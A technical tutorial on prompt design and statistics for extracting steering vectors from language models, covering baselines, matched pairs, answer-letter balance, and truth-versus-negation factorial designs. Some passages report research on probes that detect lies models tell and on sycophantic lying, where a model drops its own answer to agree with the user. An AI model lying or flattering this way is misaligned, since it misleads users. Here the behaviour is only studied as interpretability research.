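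The baseline list can also introduce a component that all the vectors share. The average of the 50 concept vectors equals the average activation of the 50 target words minus the baseline mean. This difference should be small when the target and baseline words are similar nouns. Lindsey also tested famous people, who would all differ from baseline words such as "desks" and "gondolas" by being people. The success rate was highest for abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". If their vectors used the same, mostly concrete baseline, they all contained something like "abstract rather than concrete", which could have contributed to the result.

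A shared component could make a model notice an injection, but the model couldn't use it to distinguish "bread" from "milk". Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open-source models can detect an injection without reliably identifying it, and often guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Lindsey also injected the negatives of the concept vectors, which Claude Opus 4.1 noticed about as well as the originals at a suitable strength. Negation reverses any shared component too, so a detector that responded to only one sign of that component would have missed the negated vectors. The words that the model named on those trials showed no pattern, which is unsurprising because the opposite of "bread rather than the average of 100 words" has no obvious meaning.

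### Subtracting the mean of all the concepts

A researcher studying many concepts can subtract the average across all of them, the grand mean, instead of using a separate baseline list. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token of each story onward, then subtracted the mean across emotions.

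This solves much of the anchor problem, because 1,200 stories replace the single prompt and the peculiarities of any one story mostly average out. The dependence on the reference set remains. With K concepts, the mean for concept e minus the grand mean equals

(K − 1)/K × (mean for e − average of the other K − 1 means).

The factor in front changes only the vector's length, so the other concepts act as the baseline set. Including a target word in its own baseline list therefore doesn't change the direction of its vector. With only "happy" and "sad" on the list, their vectors would be exact opposites in any model. Adding "calm" to the list would shift both vectors by the same amount.

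Whatever all the emotions share also cancels, so the "happy" vector represents happiness relative to the average emotion on the list, not relative to having no emotion. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used 23 emotions instead of 171, so its vectors are relative to a different average, even for emotions on both lists. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) took each emotion's mean activation and removed the part that lay in a subspace computed from 40 neutral stories. This can preserve what the emotions have in common, if neutral stories lack it. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the grand mean and then also removed directions found in neutral text, but thought some dataset confounds probably remained.

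Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared the grand mean with a single neutral reference on the AxBench steering tasks. The grand mean gave better steering in all three models. But in a test with ten concepts, where about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics, the grand-mean vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic made up about 72% of its squared length. Its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they used the topic labels to remove that direction, the score rose to 0.583. A topic cancels from the vector only if it is as common among the target's examples as in the average class, so adding more stories with the same skew would not remove it.

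### Choosing the anchors and the baseline

The calculations above are a reason to work on anchors before baselines. Sixteen wordings of a target and 100 baseline words require 1,616 short prompts, and each further target needs only 16 more. The wordings should differ in what they ask for, and some should avoid the target word. The two studies of emotion vectors that centred on the grand mean took this further by using whole stories, and *Reading Between The Lines* banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms from them.

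About 100 baseline words are enough if they come from the right population, which depends on the question. A broad set of nouns is sensible for steering a model towards bread in general conversation, but a researcher who wants to distinguish bread from other foods should use foods. In either case, the write-up should include the full list and report how much the vector's direction changes when a second list replaces it. Xenos and colleagues also found little benefit from a very large pool. In their tests, 5 to 10 additional concepts gave most of the improvement, and the score was lower with 50 than with 20. Their method used the pool to filter the vector as well as to centre it, so those numbers may not apply exactly here.

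Even with one anchor wording, the design is good enough for screening many words under the same protocol, especially if the test requires the model to name the right word. It also suits comparisons of two concepts, because the baseline cancels out. It is a poor basis for claims about the angle between two concepts or about what the negative of a vector means. It is also less suited to concepts that a single word doesn't capture well. For each of 500 abstract concepts, including betrayal and appreciation, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* replaced the single prompt with 20 sentences that exemplified the concept and 20 that exemplified a contrasting one.

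## Matched pairs, and what re-pairing changes

A fixed anchor leaves the peculiarities of one prompt in the vector. In a matched-pair design, each context appears on both sides of the subtraction, which improves difference-of-means. The improvement doesn't depend on which prompts are paired, because shuffling the pairs leaves the vector unchanged.

### What the subtraction cancels

Suppose the prompts in pair i share a context kᵢ, such as a topic or a question. Let v be the concept's average effect, xᵢ the extra effect it has in this context, and e the details of wording peculiar to one prompt. Then

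hᵢ⁺ = kᵢ + v + xᵢ + eᵢ⁺,
hᵢ⁻ = kᵢ + eᵢ⁻,
dᵢ = v + xᵢ + (eᵢ⁺ − eᵢ⁻).

Subtracting within a matched pair cancels the context, however large it is, so the researcher never has to measure it. Over many pairs the wording details average out, and the mean difference approaches v plus the average of the xᵢ, which is the concept's average effect over the contexts in the set. If formality shifts emails by (2, 1) and speeches by (2, −1), then 80 pairs of emails and 20 pairs of speeches give (2, 0.6), while equal numbers give (2, 0). Each is the correct average for its mix of contexts.

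Anything that changes along with the concept in every pair stays in the vector. One of Venkatesh and Kurapath's example pairs for formality contrasts a request for a professional email summarizing quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The shared topic cancels, but the differences in medium and audience remain. If every pair had this form, there would be no way to separate formality from the shift from text message to email.

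### Shuffling the same prompts

Suppose a researcher has n matched pairs and shuffles the negatives, so that positive i now goes with negative π(i). Every negative still appears exactly once, so

(1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − h⁻ of π(i)) = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/n) Σ hⱼ⁻ = Δ.

The order of the negatives makes no difference to their sum. An all-pairs design with n positives and m negatives uses each positive m times and each negative n times. Dividing by the nm differences again leaves the mean positive minus the mean negative, which is Δ. The three invented reviews show the effect of a shuffle:

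| Positive | Matched negative | Difference | Shuffled negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup (3, 1) | soup (1, 0) | (2, 1) | film (2, 4) | (1, −3) |
| film (4, 4) | film (2, 4) | (2, 0) | hotel (3, 8) | (1, −4) |
| hotel (5, 7) | hotel (3, 8) | (2, −1) | soup (1, 0) | (4, 7) |
| **Mean** | | **(2, 0)** | | **(2, 0)** |

The mean of the shuffled differences still equals v, although none of them individually looks much like v. Im and Li's theorem covers both columns, because Δ minimizes the average squared error for any pairing. The minimum error depends on the pairing, and here shuffling raises it from 0.67 to 26.7. PCA of differences uses the individual differences, so shuffling can change its result.

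The result holds only if the pairs use every positive equally often and every negative equally often. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) pairs each positive activation with the nearest negative by cosine distance, and several positives may share one negative. In the review example, this rule keeps the soup and film pairs but matches the positive hotel review with the negative film review, because their cosine similarity is 0.99, compared with 0.97 for the original hotel pair. The average then includes the film negative twice and leaves out the hotel negative, so the topics no longer balance. The result is (2.33, 1.33), about 30 degrees away from v. Deleting a faulty prompt but keeping its partner upsets the balance in the same way.

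Researchers without pairs often subtract the mean of the whole dataset from the mean of the examples that show the behaviour, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes. If those examples make up a share p of the data, the result is (1 − p)Δ, which is shorter than Δ but has the same direction, as with the grand mean of many concepts. Like Δ, it is flawed if the behaviour occurs more often in some contexts than in others.

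### How much precision matching adds

Matching helps difference-of-means by changing which prompts the researcher collects. Without matching, Δ includes the mean context of the positives minus that of the negatives. Using the same contexts on both sides makes this term exactly zero, while random sampling makes it zero only on average.

Suppose context contributes variance 9 to one entry of the activation, wording contributes variance 1, and the concept has the same effect in every prompt. With 100 positives and 100 negatives from unrelated contexts, each class mean has variance (9 + 1)/100 = 0.10, so their difference has variance 0.20. With 100 matched pairs, the contexts cancel and the difference has variance (1 + 1)/100 = 0.02. Getting the variance that low with unrelated contexts would take 1,000 examples in each class.

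In an activation with 4,000 such entries, the error in Δ typically has length √(4,000 × 0.20) ≈ 28 for unrelated contexts and √(4,000 × 0.02) ≈ 9 for matched ones. If v has length 30 and the error is perpendicular to it, the cosine between Δ and v is about 0.73 without matching and 0.96 with it.

Shuffling the matched pairs doesn't change Δ or its true variance, but it can mislead a researcher who estimates that variance from the spread of the differences. If the shuffle separates every pair, each difference contains two different contexts, so its variance is 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20 instead of 2. Dividing by 100 gives 0.20, ten times the true figure. The usual formula fails because the differences are no longer independent, since each context enters one difference with a plus sign and another with a minus sign. The 100 resulting covariances of −9, each counted twice, reduce the variance of the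 sum from 2,000 to 200, and dividing by 100² gives 0.02 again.

| Prompts and pairing | True variance of the mean | Variance if the differences were independent |
|---|---|---|
| unrelated contexts, 100 pairs | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| matched contexts, 100 matched pairs | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| matched contexts, 100 shuffled pairs | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| matched contexts, all 10,000 pairs | 0.02 | about 0.002 |
| unrelated contexts, all 10,000 pairs | 0.20 | about 0.002 |

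The all-pairs design errs in the other direction. It produces 10,000 differences from only 200 activations, and treating those differences as independent makes the estimate from unrelated contexts look a hundred times more precise than it is. To get an accurate error bar for matched prompts, a researcher can resample whole contexts, keeping both prompts of each context together.

If the concept's effect also varies between contexts with variance 4, the 100 matched pairs can still estimate its average over a wider population of contexts, but the variance of that estimate is (4 + 2)/100 = 0.06. Rewording the same 100 contexts can reduce only the 2/100 term, so the researcher has to add new contexts to reduce the 4/100 term.

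### Answer letters

In contrastive activation addition, the two prompts in a pair differ only in the final answer letter, so they are matched almost as closely as possible. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 two-option questions for each behaviour, and *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) still uses the format.

With everything else fixed, the letter itself is the obvious remaining nuisance factor. Let a be the effect of ending on "A" instead of "B". A question with the target behaviour behind "A" gives the difference v + a, and one with it behind "B" gives v − a. If a share p of the questions have the target behind "A", the mean is

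p(v + a) + (1 − p)(v − a) = v + (2p − 1)a.

The letter cancels only at p = ½. At p = 0.6 the vector contains 0.2a. If a is five times as long as v and at right angles to it, that term is as long as v and turns the vector 45 degrees away from v.

Assigning the letters by coin toss balances them only on average. With 100 questions, 2p − 1 is typically about 0.1 away from zero, which in the same example leaves a letter component half as long as v. Assigning exactly 50 questions to each letter removes this component. If the questions already exist and the split is uneven, the researcher can average the differences for the "A" questions and the "B" questions separately, then average the two results. This gives v for any split that includes both letters.

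The balance probably matters most in early layers. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations begin to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the model. Before that point v is small or absent, so even a slight imbalance could make Δ mostly a letter vector.

The wording of the options can add a second factor besides the letter. In one of Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility questions, the model can consent to a change with an answer that starts with "Yes" or refuse with one that starts with "No". If the target answer always started with "Yes", balancing the letters would not remove the difference between "Yes" and "No". In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore randomized both factors for the datasets with yes-or-no answers.

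Even so, Tan and colleagues' vectors worked better for some answers than for others. They steered two chat models on 40 datasets and measured how quickly the target answer gained on the other answer as the steering strength increased. The vector had more effect on one corrigibility dataset when the target answer was labelled "B", and on a self-awareness dataset when it was labelled "A". In many of the datasets with the weakest steering, the vector shifted the model away from the target answer on almost half of the questions. Tan and colleagues suspect that the vectors encode spurious factors. The vector may also be sound, with the later layers responding to it differently depending on the letter. Balancing the extraction prompts removes the letter's average effect from Δ but cannot make the model respond equally to every question.

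### Tight pairs or natural ones

Answer-letter pairs control the wording well, but researchers usually want to steer ordinary text. *AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) compared answer-letter pairs with more natural pairs on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The target behaviour was to deal openly with ambiguity. If a picture shows several men and the user asks what the man is holding, the model should ask which man is meant or answer for each, instead of picking one.

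Both constructions started from the same image, question and two responses, one that acknowledged the ambiguity and one that committed to a single interpretation. The free-form construction appended each response to the image and question and subtracted the activations, so differences in length and vocabulary could enter the vector. The multiple-choice construction listed both responses as options and varied only the final letter, with the target response labelled "A" and "B" equally often. In the layers that Riedler and colleagues steered, the resulting direction separated activations by behaviour with at least 99.2% accuracy and by letter with at most 50.2%, about chance.

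The experiments used three models of about eight billion parameters and two tasks, which were asking for clarification and listing the possible answers. The vector had little effect alone. On the clarification task, one model asked for clarification on 3% of ambiguous questions with the vector, 44% with an instruction in the prompt, and 92% with both. The comparison below uses both the vector and the instruction, and a classifier sets the vector's sign according to whether it classifies the question as ambiguous. A response counts as correct if it shows the behaviour on an ambiguous question or omits it on a clear one.

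| Correct responses, steering five layers | Answer-letter pairs | Free-form pairs |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, listing answers | 86.5% | 64.5% |
| Molmo2, listing answers | 74.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, listing answers | 78.5% | 68.3% |
| Average over three models and both tasks | 77.0% | 71.6% |

The tighter answer-letter pairs did better on average than the free-form pairs, but not for Molmo2. They also had an advantage, because Riedler and colleagues chose the layers using the answer-letter vectors and reused those layers for the free-form vectors. The steering strength was tuned separately for each type of vector.

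Neither construction removes differences between the responses. One model, Qwen3-8B, wrote all the responses that committed to one interpretation, and Riedler and colleagues acknowledge that its habits of wording may have influenced the vectors. Answer-letter pairs reduce the direct effect of these habits because both responses appear in both prompts. However, the chosen letter refers to a Qwen3-8B response in every negative and never in a positive, so Δ would include this difference if the model represents it.

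### Building matched prompts automatically

A single word has no obvious pair of opposite answers, so *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) matches lists of clues, as in a guessing game. To steer from "treasury" to "bank", it uses two prompts that each ask for the word that fits a set of clues. Both sets include "money" and "finance", but the positive prompt adds "teller" and "account", while the negative one adds "bonds" and "reserve". The shared clues keep the subject the same and the others supply the contrast, so the vector represents "bank rather than treasury".

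GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, with two or three shared clues and four or five distinctive ones on each side. Four filters then reduce them to about 130:

- A word check removes lists that give the answer away, use vague clues such as "thing", or differ in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checks that the shared clues fit both words and that the lists are equally difficult.
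- A probe on the model's activations tests whether the model distinguishes the positive lists from the negative ones.
- A final step merges near-duplicates.

Wang and colleagues compute the vector from the pair differences so that they can inspect each pair.

They tested 15 target words on Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o rating the shift towards the target from 0 to 2. The average was 1.28 for sentences that already suited the target word, 0.66 for sentences that led to the source word, and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. The difference between the two words' input embeddings, the vectors the model starts with, scored 0.43, 0.21 and 0.24 on the same three groups. Removing the probe filter lowered the 1.28 to 0.84, a larger drop than removing any other filter caused. The probe filter also changes what the mean estimates, because it keeps only clue lists that the model can tell apart.

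The choice of source word also affects the vector. In three examples that Wang and colleagues examined, vectors for the same target built from different source words had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4. Averaging the vectors from five source words raised the scores to 1.46 and 0.79. The averaged vector scored 0.59 on sentences that led to related words not used to build it.

Wang and colleagues also made clue lists for two behaviours and compared them with answer-letter pairs. For refusal, the clue vector scored 1.66 on harmful requests against 1.36 for the answer-letter vector, and caused less unwanted refusal on harmless ones, 0.28 against 0.58. The results for honesty were similar. The looser construction did better here, the opposite of Riedler and colleagues' average result. But the refusal clues included "sorry", "cannot" and "decline", words the model would use in a refusal,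 so the vector may have worked partly by making those words more likely. The two studies do not establish whether tighter or looser pairs generally steer better.

### Matching too much

If a researcher matches the pairs on something that is part of the concept, the subtraction removes that part too. Epidemiologists call this overmatching. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits and matched them for length, topic and sentence structure. Their descriptions of an extravert include "talkative". If talkative people write more, matching for length may remove some of the talkativeness from the extraversion vector. Li, Yang and colleagues did not test for this.

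As an invented example, suppose extraversion adds (3, 0) for an energetic tone and (0, 2) for talkativeness, for a full effect of (3, 2). If matching for length removes all of the talkativeness, every pair differs by (3, 0), which is about 34 degrees away from the full effect.

If the two sides of a pair are too similar, subtracting one from the other leaves no contrast. Wang and colleagues give "belief" and "trust" as an example of words too close in meaning. They also had GPT-4o rate how useful candidate source words would be, without measuring the words' effect on steering. The ratings were highest for words moderately similar to the target and lower for both near-synonyms and unrelated words.

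The researcher has to decide whether length is part of extraversion or a nuisance, because statistics can't determine this. A researcher who wants a model to sound extraverted in answers of a fixed length should match the pairs for length, but one who wants the whole trait should let length vary as it does between real extraverts and introverts. Building both sets of pairs and subtracting the matched vector from the unmatched one shows how much the choice matters. In the invented example, this gives (3, 2) − (3, 0) = (0, 2), which is the length component.

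## Crossing the concept with format, topic and other factors

Averaging over many matched pairs hides whether the concept shifts the activation differently across topics or formats. A factorial design can show these differences because it includes every combination of concept, topic and format. The clearest example comes from research on truth, where directions that correctly separated true from false plain statements classified their negations backwards.

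### Truth and negation

Statements can be true or false, and they can be affirmative or negated (their polarity). Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The expected activation is then

h = m + y·g + s·a + y·s·x.

Here m is the average of the four combinations, g is the effect of truth and a is the effect of polarity. The last vector, x, is the interaction, the part of truth's effect that reverses when the statement is negated. Going from false to true changes y by 2, so 2g takes the place of the concept direction v. These activations are invented:

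| Statement | y | s | y·s | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | (7, 8) |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | +1 | −1 | (5, 4) |
| Paris is not in Italy | +1 | −1 | −1 | (5, 2) |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | (3, 6) |

Subtracting false from true gives a different answer for each polarity:

- affirmative statements: 2(g + x) = (2, 4)
- negated statements: 2(g − x) = (2, −4)
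- the equal-weight average of the two: 2g = (2, 0)

Using only affirmative statements gives the vector (2, 4). The columns y and y·s are identical in the two affirmative rows, so truth and the interaction are completely aliased. When (2, 4) is used to score the negated statements, the false one wrongly scores higher than the true one, 30 to 18.

Here the y·s column is +1 whenever the statement mentions Paris together with France, with or without "not" between them. The interaction can therefore be the model's representation of two things belonging together, which is useful for recognizing true affirmative statements but is not a representation of truth.

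Whether the affirmative direction works on negated statements depends on which effect is larger, because

(g + x)·(g − x) = ‖g‖² − ‖x‖².

If x is longer than g, the two directions point more than 90 degrees apart and the affirmative direction classifies negated statements backwards. If the lengths are equal, the directions are at right angles. If g is longer, the affirmative direction transfers to negated statements.

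### Truth directions in real models

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) saw all three cases in one model, Llama-2-13B, when they compared statements about cities with their negations. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements in one set was opposite to the direction in the other. In later layers the two directions were orthogonal, and finally both sets separated along a shared direction. Marks and Tegmark suggested that one feature correlates with truth in both sets, while another, such as "close association", correlates with truth positively in one set and negatively in the other. The second feature could also be the probability the model assigns to the text. In Llama-2-70B, this probability correlated with truth at +0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones.

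Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements together with their opposites improved the probes' average accuracy on other datasets. They also added the probes' directions to the models' activations to make the models label false statements about Spanish words as true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. Adding negated city statements to the training data raised the score of the difference-of-means direction from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13B model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model. But adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13B model, although the probes became more accurate. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising and did not explain it.

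*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) used the two-direction structure to build a lie detector. One direction, corresponding to g, separates true from false statements whatever their polarity, and the other, corresponding to x, reverses with negation. The paper's Alignment Forum summary reports that the detector was 95% accurate on lies that a model told in realistic scenarios, against 79% for logistic regression. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) restates the training procedure with truth and polarity coded as ±1. In that version, least squares predicts the label from the activation rather than the activation from the label, so the resulting direction also depends on how activations vary within each class.

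A reader on the forum asked whether the general truth direction might be a mixture of features that would separate in French text, for instance. Bürger agreed that it might be, since nobody can test every change of setting, but pointed out that the direction had worked on new topics, statement types and final punctuation. The algebra supports the reader's concern, because crossing truth with polarity removes only the interaction with polarity. If every statement is in English, g still includes any part of truth's effect that is specific to English.

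Later tests found that the importance of polarity depends on the model and the layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using one layer per model. The probes beat chance on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A probe can beat chance and still make many errors, but beating chance does show that it tends to label true and false statements the right way round.

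Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the test at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 8, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. Yet in layers 4 to 10, they ranked nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. Poulis and colleagues then measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained:

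| Layer | Polarity-dependent direction | General truth direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 16 | declining | larger of the two |

If the two directions are at right angles and these shares are proportional to ‖x‖² and ‖g‖², the formula gives a cosine between the affirmative and negated directions of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is specific to a stage of the computation, not a universal property of truth. Researchers therefore have more to gain from including negations when they steer in early or middle layers than in later ones.

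### When an average suits none of the cells

The equal-weight average can be computed even if the concept's effects in different cells have little in common. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes transferred well among these five kinds of truth but did little better than chance on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the other kind, the model is prompted for a dishonest person's statements, and Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie because it violates the user's expectation.

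The second kind shows that the concept a researcher wants can be an interaction. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an ordinary prompt and −1 for one that asks for dishonesty. The label that Ying and colleagues use for honesty is then y·s. Averaging the true-minus-false differences over the two prompts gives the direction for factual truth, and taking half the difference between them gives the direction for honesty in this sense.

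A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a general direction exists despite the poor transfer. That direction was less useful for steering. Ying and colleagues added directions to Llama-3.1-8B and measured the gap in log-probability between right and wrong answers to factual questions. Directions specific to one dataset widened the gap by 0.05 on average, whereas the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small. They suggest that the general direction did worse because it mixed factual truth with sycophancy, according to Ying and colleagues. For a vector that will steer only factual answers, the effect in the factual cell may be a better choice than the average effect.

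### Partial confounding

In many prompt sets, the concept and a nuisance factor are neither fully aliased nor balanced. Suppose 90% of the positives and 50% of the negatives are about sport, and that sport shifts the activation by w. The difference of the pooled means is then

Δ = v + (0.9 − 0.5)w = v + 0.4w.

If w is three times as long as v and at right angles to it, Δ points 50 degrees away from v.

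With 100 prompts in each class, the cells are:

| | Sport | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 90 | 10 |
| Negative | 50 | 50 |

The researcher can subtract the mean negative from the mean positive within each column and then average the two differences. The topic vector cancels in both, so the result is v. If v differs between sport and other topics, the result is the equal-weight average of the two versions of v. The "other topics" column must contain a similar mix of topics in both classes, or its difference will still include a topic component.

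This correction has a cost in precision, because the ten prompts in the smallest cell now carry half the weight of the positive class. If σ² is the variance of one entry of the activation within a cell, the variance of the estimate is

¼(1/90 + 1/50 + 1/10 + 1/50)σ² ≈ 0.038σ²,

compared with 0.020σ² for 50 prompts in every cell. A regression on concept and topic without an interaction reduces it to 0.025σ² by giving the sport difference 79% of the weight. That is an improvement if the concept has the same effect in both columns, but otherwise the estimate mostly describes sport.

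Subtracting each topic's mean activation before pooling uses the same 79% weighting. In this example it gives 0.81v, which is shorter than v but points in the same direction.

All of these corrections need data in the cells they compare. If all 100 positives were about sport, the sport column would still give the concept's effect in sport, but the other column would have no positives to compare with its negatives. If, in addition, none of the negatives were about sport, v and w would be completely aliased.

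### Which factors to cross

When a factor is more common on one side of the contrast, matching or balancing it is often sufficient. Crossing is most useful when the factor may also change the concept's effect and will vary when the vector is used. If every future prompt will be an English chat message, a researcher can keep the language constant and accept a vector for English chat.

Conversation format is worth crossing with truth when building a truth vector. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) trained probes on statements and short conversations in two 8-billion-parameter models. The probes worked on other short conversations that ended in a lie, but worked poorly when small talk followed the lie. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had subtracted the mean activation for every format and topic, which removes the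 average effect of each but leaves its interaction with truth.

Transfer from short to long conversations improved greatly when every conversation ended with a request to judge whether it contained lies. A request to count letters also helped, but less. Part of the poor transfer therefore came from reading the activation at different closing words, which researchers can avoid by ending every conversation with the same words.

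Poulis and colleagues presented each statement either alone or after a question such as "Is the following correct?" Directions from statements alone had low cosine similarity with directions from statements that followed a question, but changing the question's wording produced very similar directions. When choosing the levels of a factor, a researcher would therefore learn more from crossing truth with the presence of a question than from adding several wordings of the question.

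Each extra two-level factor doubles the number of cells, so five factors, including the concept, make 32 cells. The number of prompts doesn't have to grow as well. If 320 prompts are spread evenly over the 32 cells, 160 are still positive and 160 negative. As long as the scatter within cells is the same, the variance of the concept's average effect is then the same as in a design with two cells of 160. The extra work is writing sensible prompts for unusual combinations.

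A fractional design omits some combinations in a planned way. With truth, polarity and the presence of a question, half of the eight cells might be:

| Truth | Polarity | Question |
|---|---|---|
| true | affirmative | yes |
| true | negated | no |
| false | affirmative | no |
| false | negated | yes |

Polarity and question are each balanced between true and false, so their separate effects cancel. But with "yes" coded as +1 and "no" as −1, their product is +1 in both true rows and −1 in both false rows, so subtracting the means gives twice the sum of g and the polarity-by-question interaction. If the question changes how the model represents "not", that change becomes part of the truth vector.

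Halving a larger design is safer. With five factors, the researcher can keep the 16 cells whose five codes multiply to +1. The concept's effect is then aliased only with the four-way interaction of the other factors, which is often small. The researcher can't check that it is small, because the 16 cells can't separate the two effects.

### Removing a confound afterwards

Xenos and colleagues developed contrastive covariance steering for cases where the researcher has no topic labels and can't write new prompts. It needs only the concept labels, and uses the spread of the other concepts' activations to determine which parts of a vector to discard.

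The method starts from the target's mean activation minus the grand mean. For each concept c, it computes a scatter matrix S_c, the average of zzᵀ, where z is an activation minus the grand mean. For a unit vector u, the number uᵀS_c u is the mean squared score of that concept's examples along u. The method then forms

A = S_target − r × (average of S_c over the other concepts)

and finds the k directions at right angles to one another with the largest total value of uᵀAu. These are the leading eigenvectors of A. The steering vector is the part of the original vector that lies in their span. The number r sets how strongly variation in the other concepts counts against a direction.

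In the test with skewed topics, the method nearly restored the grand-mean vector's original score of 0.565. The "oracle" version used the true topic labels.

| Vector from the skewed data | Steering score | Cosine with the topic direction |
|---|---|---|
| Grand mean | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 0.543 | 0.071 |
| Oracle | 0.583 | 0 by construction |

Contrastive covariance steering recovered about 86% of the gap between the grand-mean vector and the oracle. It succeeds when the nuisance factor varies enough among the other concepts' examples. A short calculation shows how much variation is enough. It assumes ten concepts and a nuisance feature that adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to everything else, whenever the feature is present.

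| Target examples with the feature | Examples of each other concept with it | Mean square, target | Mean square, others | Difference at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.61 | 0.10 | +0.51 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.81 | 0.01 | +0.80 |

A negative difference counts against keeping the feature's direction, and a positive one counts in favour. The method would therefore tend to remove the feature in the top row and keep it in the other two. Removing it in the middle row would require an r above 6. The bottom row describes the target concept, which is present in all its own examples and in none of the others. The method cannot distinguish the concept from a formatting habit that appears in exactly the same examples.

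The projection also relies on the assumption that the concept varies more in the target's examples than in those of the other nine concepts. A vector for calmness could lose its main component if the other nine were emotions that differ widely in excitement.

The results with Llama-3.1-8B on AxBench suggest that the choice of r matters in practice. With 32 directions, the score was 0.61 at r = 1 and 0.75 when Xenos and colleagues tuned r for each concept. An instruction in the prompt scored 0.97.

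### Pairs that change several concepts

Some pairs change several concepts at once, as when a negative sentence in the past tense becomes a positive one in the present tense. If the researcher knows what changed in each pair, these pairs can still give a separate vector for each concept. Let C have one row per pair and one column per concept, with entries that record how much each concept changed. If D holds the activation differences and V the concept vectors, then

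D = CV + noise.

Least squares recovers every row of V without bias if C has full column rank, meaning no column is a weighted sum of the others. This is the estimability test applied to changes instead of levels.

Suppose three pairs each change two of the concepts sentiment, tense and voice (active or passive):

d₁ = sentiment + tense,
d₂ = tense + voice,
d₃ = sentiment + voice.

No single pair isolates a concept, but d₁ − d₂ + d₃ is twice the sentiment vector, and similar sums give the other two vectors. If a given entry of each activation has variance σ², that entry of the sentiment estimate has variance ¼ × 3 × 2σ² = 1.5σ². Three pairs that each changed one concept would give a variance of 2σ² for each vector. The estimates from mixed pairs have lower variance because all three pairs contribute to each one, but they are valid only if the concepts' effects are additive.

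Having as many pairs as concepts isn't always enough. Suppose formality is a fourth concept, and four pairs change sentiment and tense, tense and voice, voice and formality, and formality and sentiment, each by one unit. Then d₁ − d₂ + d₃ − d₄ is zero apart from noise, so C has rank 3 and the four concept vectors can't be separated. Adding a pair that changes only sentiment would fix this.

### When the changes are unknown

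Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, address the harder case in which nobody has recorded what changed. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Theirs takes the difference d between two activations. An encoder r turns d into a short list of numbers, intended as the amounts by which each concept changed, and a decoder q turns the list back into a difference. Both are linear apart from constant offsets. Training minimizes

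the average of ‖d − q(r(d))‖²,

subject to the condition that r(d) has on average at most β nonzero entries. Counting nonzero entries is hard to optimize, so in practice Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of absolute values instead.

Reconstruction alone would not identify the concepts, because if two vectors v₁ and v₂ explain the differences, so do v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂ with different coefficients. The limit on nonzero coefficients helps to choose between these two sets of vectors. A pair that changes only the first concept needs one nonzero coefficient with v₁ and v₂, but two with their sum and difference.

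Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the concept vectors under four assumptions:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
- The vectors of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than entries in an activation.
- The changes across all pairs span every combination of these concepts.
- For each concept, every other concept changes in some pairs where this one stays fixed. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

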